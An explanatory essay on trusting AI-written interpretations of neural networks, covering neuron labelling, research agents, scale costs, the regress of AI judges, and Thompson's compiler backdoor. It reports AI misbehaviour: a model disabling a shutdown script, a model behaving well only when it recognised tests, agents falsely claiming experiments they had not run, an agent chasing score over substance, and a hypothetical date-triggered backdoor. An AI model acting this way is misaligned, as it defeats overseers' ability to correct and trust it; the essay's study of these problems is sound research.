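# Trusting interpretations of AI systems produced by other AI systems

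## What AI explainers are and what they produce

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers that determine how a network works, so anyone who wants to know what a given part does has to study it and write down a conclusion, such as "this part responds to legal language". For years researchers wrote these conclusions themselves, but other AI models now write most of them. These explanations are hard to trust because AI models produce fluent, specific prose whether or not it is true, and readers seldom have a correct explanation to compare it with.

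### The parts that need explaining

The *subject model* is the network being studied, and the *explainer* is the AI system that writes explanations of it. The subject model is usually a language model, which processes text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Each of its layers takes in a long list of numbers called the residual stream, adds its own values to those numbers, and passes the result to the next layer. An *activation* is the number or list of numbers that some part of the network produces on a particular input.

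A *neuron* is a single unit whose activation is one number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the word for the units inside a layer's MLP block, one of the main stages of computation in each layer. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. The neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So every neuron has an input side, the texts that make it fire, and an output side, the fixed list, which can push the model towards some next tokens and away from others. The two sides need not match, and many bad explanations come from looking at only one.

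Neurons were the obvious thing to explain first, but they proved hard to explain because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, meaning that it seems to represent several unrelated concepts. The leading theory was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts, and researchers proposed separating the concepts with a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). They train the SAE to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tested automated explainers on SAE features in the SPAR research programme in 2025, put the number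 of features at hundreds of thousands per layer.

Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that an OpenAI project in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a recent open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative half of a neuron's range) have one main job. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, also gives a new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, which is that it responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards, a shape also found in fox faces and some flames. DeepTech深科技 points out that the 1.7% and the 90% come from different models, tools and standards, so they don't show a change over time. AI agents also did much of the work of examining the neurons,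 so the new optimism rests partly on AI-produced explanations, whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

Neurons and features do little by themselves. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that implement base-10 addition. Researchers can build circuits from either neurons or features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a description in terms of neurons need not involve more parts. To test whether a part matters, researchers use *ablation*. They switch the part off, or replace its activation with something uninformative such as its average, and see how the output changes.

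### One-shot labels

The simplest way to get an explanation from an AI model is to show it texts on which a neuron fires and ask for a label. OpenAI researchers did this at scale in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the explainer was the far larger GPT-4. The team ran the subject model over 50,000 texts, kept the 20 that made a given neuron fire most strongly, and gave GPT-4 their tokens along with the neuron's activation on each one. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase as the explanation. To score the phrase, another model predicted the neuron's activations from it. The team also tried showing GPT-4 random texts, but the texts with the strongest activations worked better.

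Delphi, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, does much the same for SAE features, and Parkhamchuk and Payne describe it as the current standard. They compared its explanations for the first 50 features of one dictionary with human-written ones and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the output. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of weekday markers and time ranges for a feature that a person could describe as "temporal information in formal event announcements". Only two were flatly false. One of these was "short substrings", for a feature whose actual pattern was tokens ending in "u".

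Explainers' labels are sometimes outright false, but more often they are true of the texts that the explainer saw and wrong about the part of the model they describe. In Goodfire's work on neurons, for example, an automated tool labelled one neuron a "polysemantic comma neuron". Researchers who studied the neuron more closely found that it tracked Colorado, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote about hiking.

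The first label is understandable. It describes a neuron that fired on commas in passages that did not seem to share a subject, and both observations could be accurate. A language model's activation at a comma depends on the words before it, and American place names are often written with commas, so a neuron that tracks Colorado could easily fire on them. An explainer that focuses on the token where the neuron fires will find a comma, while one that considers the passage might identify the state. Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a neuron for the Titanic. A tool labelled that neuron as having unrelated functions, when often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

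### Research agents

One-shot labelling cannot catch such a mistake because the explainer has no way to request another text. A *research agent*, by contrast, is an explainer that runs its own experiments over several steps and revises its explanation between them. MAIA, an early research agent for image models, used GPT-4V as the explainer and gave it tools to fetch the images on which a neuron fires most, generate new images from a description, and edit an image, along with a log of earlier results. Atkinson and Feucht count MAIA's ability to propose a new experiment based on the last one as perhaps its more important advance over the OpenAI method.

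The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built illustrates the loop. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They came from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on a single layer. The agent first collects the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, a sample of texts on which it fires more weakly, and the next tokens that the feature makes more likely. The weaker examples matter because an agent that sees only the strongest ones tends to focus on patterns that hold only for those.

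Next, the agent writes down a hypothesis and tests it with its own texts. If the evidence suggests that a feature fires on the word "video", the agent can write sentences that should make it fire, or sentences that use the word without the supposed meaning. In one run, it tried sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responded to recorded evidence rather than video in general. The agent can also write a pair of sentences that differ only in the element under test. This would be the natural choice for the comma neuron, where the agent could keep every comma in a sentence, swap Colorado for Ohio, and compare the results. Finally, it can look for cases that would disprove its hypothesis.

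Besides changing the subject model's input, the agent can intervene on its internals by *steering*. It raises or lowers the feature's activation while the subject model is writing, then compares the text with what the model writes without steering. The best strength was around 2 to 3 on the tool's scale, and higher values produced gibberish. The agent then scores its draft explanation with automatic tests of how well the draft predicts the feature's behaviour, revises it, and repeats the process. It saves notes on its findings as it works and rereads them before writing the final version. Parkhamchuk and Payne added the notes after they saw that good observations from early in a run were missing from the final text.

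All this cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $27,000 for the whole 16,000-feature dictionary, which covers one layer of a small model.

The loop also doesn't guarantee that the final explanation reflects the best evidence the agent found. In several runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into something worse. On one feature, it sensibly ran five rounds of tests on four different theories, but then reworded its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain in score, without investigating further. Readers can at least see that this happened because the agent leaves a transcript, whereas a one-shot label comes with only a list of texts. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, promotes this kind of record as an advantage. Its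 agents propose competing hypotheses, test them with targeted prompts and leave a trace that others can audit.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents to study neurons that respond to more than one concept, which single-pass labelling handles badly. DeepTech深科技 reports that the agents in Goodfire's work also check which other neurons feed into the one under study and which receive its output. These connections are a different kind of information from a list of texts, and they matter for the harder claims discussed below.

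### Activation verbalizers

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes the whole list of numbers at one point in the subject model, on one input, and describes it in prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the version Anthropic uses. This version starts as a copy of the subject model and learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the numbers.

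A label is a general statement about one part of the network that should hold for any input, while a verbalizer's paragraph is about everything the activation encodes at one token of one text. It might mention the user's occupation, which the model has inferred from context. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, verbalizers turned up cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test while its written answer never mentioned one. Auditors want to know about such cases, but a reader has no easy way to check these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards the descriptions for being faithful, that is, for describing what the network really computes. They backed up their audit findings with independent methods.

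### What fires it, what it adds, and why the model did that

"This is a Colorado neuron" could be any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

Most labels describe the input that makes a neuron fire, such as text about Colorado. Researchers can check such a label by measuring the neuron's activations on many texts, including texts on which it should stay quiet. They disagree about how far down the range of activations to look. For the SAE features that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, the weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the clean cases at the top, so a label based on the top texts covers only a small part of what the feature does. Weak activations may matter little, at least for neurons. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,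 the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so an explanation can perhaps leave them out. But a neuron can also respond strongly to something that seldom comes up. The same paper documents a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, which a short list of top texts could easily miss.

The hiking result supports a claim about the neuron's effect on output. Turning a neuron up and reading what the model writes gives evidence of what the neuron contributes, which texts on which it fires can't provide, however many there are. On its own, the hiking result would have suggested a neuron for outdoor sports. Colorado is the better interpretation because it explains both the firing pattern and the steering result, while commas explain neither the state nor the trails. However, steering can push an activation to values that ordinary text never produces, where the model may behave differently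 than it does in normal use.

Some neurons make sense only in terms of their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases, but it looks highly polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. The automated description of when it activates does not mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, which suggests that at least some apparent polysemanticity comes from looking only at inputs. SAE features pose the same difficulty. About 15% of those that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined mainly served to predict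 the next token, and every automated method they tried explained these wrongly. Their agent had a steering tool for explaining such features but rarely used it, because the results did not raise its score.

People usually care most about the third claim, which is about why the network behaved as it did. Suppose a model names Denver as the capital of Colorado, and someone says it did so because of the Colorado neuron. The neuron fired, and turning it up produces Colorado-related text, but neither fact shows that the answer depended on it. To show that, one has to intervene on the network and measure whether the answer changes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* distinguishes two conditions. A group of neurons is *necessary* if ablating it substantially changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is *sufficient* if the probabilities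 stay largely the same when researchers keep the group and ablate the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one case, six neurons plus four that are always on were enough to preserve the prediction after researchers removed all other MLP computation in six layers. The median divergence from the original probabilities was 0.053, where zero means no change.

Many prompts in the same study remain unexplained, perhaps because the computation behind them involves too many neurons or because the search missed the right ones. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If a model still answers "Denver" with the Colorado neuron switched off, this shows that it can produce the answer without that neuron, but the neuron may still have contributed to the original answer. A verbalizer's paragraph has a similar limit. A statement that the model's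 state represents the conversation as a test is at best evidence that the information was there, and it would take a further experiment to find out whether the information changed the model's answer.

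## Whether people could do the work without them

In principle, people could go back to writing the explanations themselves. The usual argument that they can't is about scale:

1. To know that a model is safe, people need explanations of most of its parts.
2. A model has too many parts for people to explain.
3. AI systems can explain that many.

If all of this is true, AI systems will have to write most of the explanations. Arithmetic largely settles who could explain a whole model, but researchers disagree much more about whether anyone needs to.

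### Counting the parts

OpenAI's 2023 project covered 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 51,200 hours, or a little over 25 years of full-time work. Newer models have more neurons. The figures in inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) imply about 1.33 million for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that is much smaller than the leading models. Feature dictionaries can be even larger. Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

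The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and agent costs of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, which is what Parkhamchuk and Payne paid. Their subject model was small, so the cost for a larger one is probably higher.

| Parts to explain | Number | Human hours at ten minutes each | Working years | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 51,200 | 26 | $120,000 to $520,000 |
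| Neurons in Gemma 3 27B | 1.33 million | 222,000 | 111 | $520,000 to $2.3 million |
| Each million features in a dictionary | 1 million | 167,000 | 83 | $390,000 to $1.7 million |

A total of 111 working years is 111 people working for one year. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $11 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. So if ten minutes were enough, people could do the work, though more slowly than AI systems and at several times the price.

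But ten minutes per neuron is probably not enough. It gives a person time to read the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and write a phrase about them. An automated tool that did roughly the same thing mistook the Colorado neuron for a comma neuron. Sometimes a person can't write even a phrase. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic had neurons in a small one-layer model rated in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. (Cammarata blames the tools and models of the time.) Spending a day on experiments for each neuron in Gemma 3 27B would take more than 5,000 working years, and people would have to redo much of the work for the next model.

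Explaining how the parts interact is a bigger job, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A network with *n* neurons has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 47 billion for GPT-2 XL and nearly 900 billion for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma has about four times as many neurons but 19 times as many pairs. At 39 cents a pair, having agents study all of Gemma's pairs would cost around $350 billion, and groups of three or more neurons would cost far more. Nobody would study every pair, since most probably have little to do with each other and the circuits that researchers have found are sparse. But someone still has to find the combinations that matter, and agents can't do that by brute force any more than people can.

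AI systems can explain every neuron in a large model if "explain" only means "write an explanation". If one-shot labels for every neuron in Gemma 3 27B failed as often as those that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined (19 out of 50), about half a million of them would be bad. The real rate could be quite different for another model and a better explainer, but even a 1% rate would leave more than 13,000 bad labels.

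### Cammarata's estimate and its critics

Cammarata's October 2026 essay is the most optimistic recent case for covering whole networks. Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits rather than features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, and should "run experiments at agentic scale" to test their explanations.

The essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata suggests treating them as a rough guide. They depend on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. If the same shares held for Gemma 3 27B, between 53,000 and 107,000 of its neuron poles would not yet be understood.

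*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports several researchers' objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

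The 90% and 0.01% figures probably measure different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles that have a recognisable main job. Someone could know that one neuron tracks Colorado and another tracks capital cities without knowing how the model arrives at Denver, let alone why it agrees to one dangerous request and refuses another. If Hilton means the computation that neurons carry out together, both figures could be roughly right, and a complete set of labels would be only the start of an explanation.

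Critics also have reasons to doubt the 90% itself. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a post that describes its own results as highly experimental, reports that most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic and that looking at their activations is usually uninformative. Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, so the two findings don't directly conflict. More generally, what a neuron seems to do may depend on the texts that researchers show the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and lists some on which its results might not hold, including gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Safety researchers worry most about unusual inputs, and an explanation that is accurate for news articles and recipes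 could be useless for a jailbreak.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

Even if people can understand most neurons individually, a model may use too many of them at once for anyone to follow. The best evidence on this comes from inneratom-ai, who extended the ablation experiment by Tigges and colleagues described above. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in prediction error, they measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

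Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they run all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose roughly sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, though these families span narrower ranges of size.

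At ten minutes each, a person would need almost 24 working years to explain 286,000 neurons, nearly as long as for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and those explanations would cover a single token. Many of them would also be useful for the next token, so the total time wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The test is also demanding, since it requires almost all of the model's predictive ability on ordinary text. Someone who only wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may need far fewer neurons, as in the case above where ten were enough to preserve a prediction across six layers.

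inneratom-ai also found that the original result looks less sparse when one counts all the neurons involved. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested is a *mixture of experts*, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Their figure left out a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together and keeps just enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. Both figures are still below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

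inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate next, with a labelling study. The results so far don't contradict it, because a network could consist entirely of neurons with one clear job each and still use hundreds of thousands of them at a time. They do suggest that larger models will be harder for people to follow, even if each neuron is no harder to label.

### Whether safety needs most of the model

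The best reason to want explanations of most of a model is that some failures are too rare to find by testing. Researchers who don't know which parts would cause such a failure can't tell which parts are safe to leave unexplained. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers could sample its answers for months and see nothing wrong. Hilton therefore thinks that examining a model's internals is more promising for this problem than studying its behaviour, though his team's language-model experiments used transformers with only one to four layers.

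*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. Most of these neurons may well be useless, but people who skipped them all could miss one that detects a rare trigger, because it would also stay inactive until the trigger appeared.

ARC, where Hilton works, is trying to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and use them to detect misalignment, which *Returning to ARC* calls "an ambitious bet". Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, reports that the team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and saw several persistent obstacles. One is *self-repair*: when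 researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure what the ablated part did. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment, but argues that interpretability can be useful without it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also argues for working on problems where researchers can measure whether they have succeeded.

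The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and features from SAEs worked no better than the pattern from the two prompts.

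*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, in which researchers investigated a model's behaviour without looking at its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

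*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this way of working favours improving measurements over gaining understanding. The examples are also limited as evidence because each began with behaviour that someone had already noticed, either a suspiciously perfect score or a disabled script. Researchers who know what they are looking for can often find it with a pair of prompts, but Hilton's model shows no unusual behaviour before 2032 from which they could work out what to look for.

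How much of a model people need to explain depends on what they want to establish. A few good explanations may be enough to find out why a model did something odd, and the pragmatic programme has produced real results of this kind. To show that a model contains no hidden trigger, people would need to explain nearly all of it, including how its parts combine, and nobody has come close to doing that for a leading model. People who want only a few explanations could manage without AI systems, but they may still use them because it is cheaper and faster. Google DeepMind says one of the field's successes is that researchers have made investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out.

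### Writing explanations and checking them

Barez proposes that AI agents investigate a model and write explanations for experts in the field where people use it. In one of his examples, a doctor asks why a diagnostic system suggested a condition. The explanation is that the system linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, so the doctor spots the mistake. Barez judges explanations by whether they let experts catch such errors.

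The doctor in this example is well placed to judge the reasoning described in the explanation, but can't tell whether the system really reasoned that way. If the agent made up the link to iron deficiency, the doctor will correct a mistake the system never made and may miss its actual mistake. Someone or something else has to check that the explanation is faithful.

The argument from scale shows at most that AI systems have to write the explanations. To conclude that they also have to check them, we would have to assume that every explanation needs its own check and that checking one takes a person about as long as writing it. Neither is obviously true. A person who spends ten minutes checking each of 1,000 randomly chosen explanations will finish in about a month, whether the full set contains 16,000 or 16 million. And some answers are much easier to check than to find. It can take a computer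 years to find the prime factors of a large number, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying them together. Explanations of neural networks may not be that easy to check, but we can't tell either way from the number of neurons in a model.

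## The regress of checking the checker

The cheapest way to check a million explanations is to use a *judge*, another AI model that scores explanations or accepts some and rejects others. OpenAI's 2023 project used something similar, a model that predicted a neuron's activations from its label. But a judge is usually a neural network too, and nobody knows in detail how it reaches its decisions. Anyone who doubts an explanation because it came from an opaque network has the same reason to doubt the judge's approval. A third network could check the judge, but it would need checking for the same reason.

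*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, a system for evaluating interpretability research done by AI agents. It checks whether the agents followed their plan, reruns their experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to new cases. The failures it found include agents claiming to have run ablation studies when the code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents.

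### A chain, a circle or a stopping point

Philosophers have puzzled over a more general version of this problem since antiquity. In *Infinitism*, Klein describes someone who gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. The reasons either go on forever, repeat, or stop at something with no further reason behind it. Philosophers often call this Agrippa's trilemma.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a principle that helps to locate the difficulty. To believe something because of some evidence, a person needs good grounds for the evidence and also good grounds for thinking that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. Suppose someone predicts that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on his palm is short. They may be quite right that the line is short, but they have no reason to think that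 palm lines have anything to do with length of life. A judge's approval is in the same position as the lifeline. Anyone can see that the judge accepted an explanation, but it is much harder to know whether that makes the explanation more likely to be right. (Some philosophers reject the second requirement and think it is enough if the connection really exists.)

In an endless chain, each judge has another judge behind it. Nobody can run infinitely many models, so at best this amounts to a promise to add another judge whenever someone doubts the last one. Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, starts from the idea that good reasons are typically probabilistic, and this makes the chain look less hopeless. Suppose an explanation has a 90% chance of being right if the judge that approved it is reliable, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Suppose the same figures hold for each judge, depending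 on the judge that approved it in turn. If *p* is the probability that one judge is reliable, then the probability that it approved something good is

0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*

Each step therefore multiplies the influence of everything behind it by 0.4. With five judges, the explanation has an 83.5% chance of being right if the last judge is certainly reliable, and 82.5% if it is certainly unreliable. Extending the chain forever gives 83.3%. So a long chain can give a definite answer even if nobody knows whether its last judge is reliable. However, the answer depends entirely on the 90% and 50% figures, so the chain doesn't help someone who has no grounds for them.

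Checking is circular when the support for an explanation leads back to the network that wrote it. The clearest case is a model that grades its own explanations, but two copies of one model checking each other are nearly as circular. Anthropic's activation verbalizers are partly circular, because the verbalizer and the model that rebuilds activations from its descriptions both start as copies of the subject model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together. They aren't fully circular, because the rebuilt activations are compared with the real ones.

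The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a source of belief can support itself. Someone could test their eyesight by looking at a table, seeing that it is red, noting that it also looks red to them, and counting this as a success. After a hundred objects they would have a perfect score, even if their eyes were terrible. A judge that marked its own past verdicts would do equally well. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are supported by how well they fit together, would reject the picture of one belief resting on another. Their view has some merit in interpretability, since labeling a neuron "Colorado" would be more credible if the neurons feeding into it responded to Denver and the Rocky Mountains. But if one explainer wrote all the labels, a good fit may only show that its mistakes are consistent.

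Foundationalists hold that reasons stop at beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs for their justification, such as the belief that one has a headache. The equivalent for interpretability would be a check whose result people can reasonably accept without using another opaque network. Reading a neuron's activation on a given sentence is one candidate, because an ordinary program can do it. But the need for a stopping point doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. The regress argument doesn't rule out that nobody is justified in believing anything. That is absurd as a claim about beliefs in general, but it isn't absurd to say that nobody is yet justified in believing a particular explanation of a neuron.

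### What one judge adds

A fallible judge can still be useful. Suppose 70% of an explainer's explanations are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, the judge accepts 630 of the 700 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 720 it accepts, 87.5% are right.

More generally, if a share *p* of the explanations are right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted explanations that are right is

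*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The judge's contribution is easier to see in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an explanation is right are 7 to 3. An acceptance multiplies them by *a*/*b*, which is 3 here, so the odds become 7 to 1. The table starts with these figures and then changes one at a time.

| Explanations that are right | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted ones that are right |
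|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 99% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 90% | 70.0% |

Accepting fewer wrong explanations helps a great deal, while accepting more right ones barely helps. In the bottom row, the judge accepts wrong explanations as readily as right ones, so its approval is no evidence that an explanation is right. A judge that considered only the prose might do nearly as badly, because a *confabulation*, a fluent and specific but false statement, reads much like a true one. Even with the figures in the top row, a judge that checked one label for every neuron in Gemma 3 27B would accept about 120,000 wrong labels.

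To measure how often a judge accepts wrong explanations, researchers need a set of explanations that they know to be wrong. If they let a second network decide which ones those are, its mistakes will distort the measurement. Suppose the second network is a copy of the judge that always gives the same verdict. The judge then rejects everything the copy rejects, so it appears never to accept a wrong explanation. The researchers would conclude that all the accepted explanations are right, when only 87.5% are. A network with the same error rates but independent mistakes would make the judge look worse than it is. A quarter of the explanations that such a network rejects are right, and the judge accepts most of those, so it would seem to accept 45% of wrong explanations instead of 30%.

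Estimating what share of explanations were right to begin with raises the same difficulty. Parkhamchuk and Payne could count the bad labels in their sample only because they had human-written labels to compare them with.

### Thompson's compiler

Computer security has a well-studied version of the regress. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the computer runs but people can read only with great difficulty. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, explains how to hide code in a compiler so that nobody can find it by reading the source.

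Thompson first changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But the C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers needed an existing copy to build each new one. Thompson therefore added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. After building this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from it would still contain them.

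The lecture also gives a harmless example of how an executable can contain something that is no longer in its source. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source and builds the compiler. The programmer can then change the source to define the symbol in terms of itself, leaving the number 11 only in the executable. Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

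An explanation of a neural network is a bit like the source code in this story. People can read the explanation, but the network is what runs, and they depend on a translator they can't inspect to make the two correspond. The explainer translates in the opposite direction than a compiler does, from the unreadable version to the readable one, but someone still can't learn whether a neuron "responds to legal language" by studying that phrase. Thompson's backdoor was deliberate and most bad explanations are probably errors, but an error shared by the explainer and the judge can survive any number of checks.

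Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect the attack, based on an idea by Henry Spencer. It needs a second compiler that people trust. If the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
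3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The program from step 1 will normally look nothing like the suspect executable, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if the source is accurate, both programs do the same thing, so they should produce identical output when they compile the same code. If the suspect compiler has a backdoor that isn't in its source, the program from step 1 won't have it, and the comparison in step 3 will fail. Wheeler proved formally that, given certain assumptions, a match shows that the source and the executable correspond. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

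People who use a second compiler still have to trust that it doesn't contain the same backdoor, and to trust the program that compares the files. They also have to read the source, since a match doesn't show that the source is harmless. Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange with Wheeler, pointed out that the chain of trust could go on forever unless people at some point take something on blind faith.

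Wheeler nevertheless thinks that the second compiler makes a fundamental difference, and this seems right. An attacker now has to subvert both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack or even write it from scratch. The second compiler can be slow and lack most features, because it only has to compile one program. It could even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test.

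A match is stronger evidence when the compilers differ more. The developers of GNU Mes, a C compiler for building an operating system up from source code, rebuilt it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC. They got identical files every time, and later got the same result with another compiler. Wheeler considers this a real but limited gain in confidence because the systems used for checking were so similar.

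Interpretability has no equivalent of step 3. Two explainers that both interpret a neuron correctly will rarely describe it in the same words. Someone has to decide whether "Colorado" and "places in the southern Rockies" are the same explanation, and in an automated pipeline another judge usually does this.

### Starting from a weaker model

People could also try to build up trust gradually, starting with a weak model that they have good reason to trust, using it to check a somewhat stronger one, and then using each checked model to check the next until they reach the models they want to understand. A weak model may be incapable of elaborate deception, and researchers may have had longer to study it. But it can't reliably check a stronger model if it can't follow what that model is doing.

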